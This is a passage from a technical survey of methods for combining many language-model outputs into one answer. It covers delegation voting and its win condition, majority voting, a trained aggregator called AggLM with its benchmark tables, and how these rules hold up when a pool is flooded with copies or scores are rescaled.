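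The paper works out when this overturns a majority. Suppose $k$ groups support A and $m$ groups support B, with $n = k + m$ and $k$ at least as large as $m$. Let $r = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ be the ratio of weight passed on to weight kept, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the passed weight that goes to the other side. If all groups on one side are alike, B wins when

$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A - r_B\lambda_B) > k - m.$$

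On one philosophy question, ten groups supported a wrong answer and six supported the right one. The ten groups kept 29% of their votes on average and sent 53% of the rest to the other side, while the six kept 33% and sent 48% to the other side. The left-hand side of the condition is then about 5.4, which exceeds the margin of 4, so the right answer won. The formula predicted the winner on 96.5% of the contested questions won by one of the two leading answers. It also shows that a lead of 12 to 4 cannot be overturned if the larger side keeps at least two thirds of its votes.

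The condition does not depend on which answer is correct. On one engineering question, the two leading answers tied at seven groups each, and delegation chose the wrong one because the groups that gave it agreed more internally.

Overall, delegation scored 42.21% and majority voting 40.71%, a difference of 181 questions. The comparison favours delegation because the researchers counted every tied majority vote as wrong. A random tie-break would choose the right answer in half of the two-way ties that include it, so 362 such ties, or 3% of the questions, would erase the gain. Two of the paper's three worked examples are ties. The majority vote was also taken among the 16 groups, which is coarser than an ordinary count of all 128 outputs.

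Delegation would also be easy to flood with copies. Eight copies of one output agree completely, so as a group they keep their whole vote, and several such groups with similar reasoning can attract weight from the others. The discounts in the previous section reduce an output's weight when it closely resembles other outputs, whereas delegation can increase it.

### A trained model that writes the answer

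A system can also give all the outputs to another model and have it write the answer, rather than choosing one of them. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model called AggLM to do this with sets of eight solutions. Training rewarded the model whenever its final answer was right. The training data contained every set in which the majority was wrong, plus half as many sets in which it was right. Training only on sets with a wrong majority gave little improvement over an untrained model.

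The table compares AggLM with other rules on outputs from Qwen3-1.7B, with and without extended reasoning. The reward model has 72 billion parameters.

| Rule | AIME 2024, reasoning on | HMMT 2025, reasoning on | AIME 2024, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 50.9% | 22.8% | 11.8% |
| Majority voting | 67.9% | 26.7% | 18.1% |
| Best-of-N | 56.6% | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| Reward-weighted voting | 62.3% | 18.0% | 26.5% |
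| AggLM | 70.7% | 32.1% | 30.0% |

The ranking of the older rules depends on the generator, as it did in the replay. Majority voting beat the reward model by a wide margin when the outputs came from extended reasoning, but lost to it otherwise. AggLM performed best in all three cases and wrote about a third as much text as a new solution would have needed. Its advantage over majority voting was largest when the most common answer had few votes.

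AggLM can also return an answer that no output gave, which no rule that selects from the pool can do. On one geometry problem, all eight solutions were wrong, with answers such as 15, 28 and 508, but AggLM worked out the right answer, 510.

This freedom comes with no guarantee that the method satisfies any axiom. The training rewarded right answers and did not enforce support monotonicity or independence of clones. The order of the solutions in the prompt or a persuasive tone could affect the result. A designer can test for such failures but cannot rule them out by examining a formula, as one can for a vote count.

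### Copies and rescaled scores

All four comparisons measured average accuracy on unmanipulated model outputs. None tested whether adding many copies of an output to a pool or rescaling a scorer's numbers changed the winner. Rescaling could have changed the result of only one of the rules, the reward-weighted voting that Zhao and colleagues tested. On HMMT 2025, that rule was less accurate than a single output, while majority voting and best-of-N were both more accurate than a single output. Negative scores could again be the cause, but confirming this would require a test with shifted scores.

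Average accuracy is also a poor guide to resistance to flooding. Suppose a judge gives the top three ranks in a pool of eight to outputs for A, the right answer, and the other five to outputs for B. Majority voting returns B, while all the hybrids return A. If copies of B's best output are added and the judge ranks them next to the original, just below A's three, B needs seven copies to win with $t = 2$ and 15 with $t = 4$. The judge's first choice remains A however many copies there are, as long as they do not disturb the ranking. In the replay, the accuracies for $t = 2$ to $4$ differed by at most 0.13 points, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would see no reason to prefer one exponent to another.
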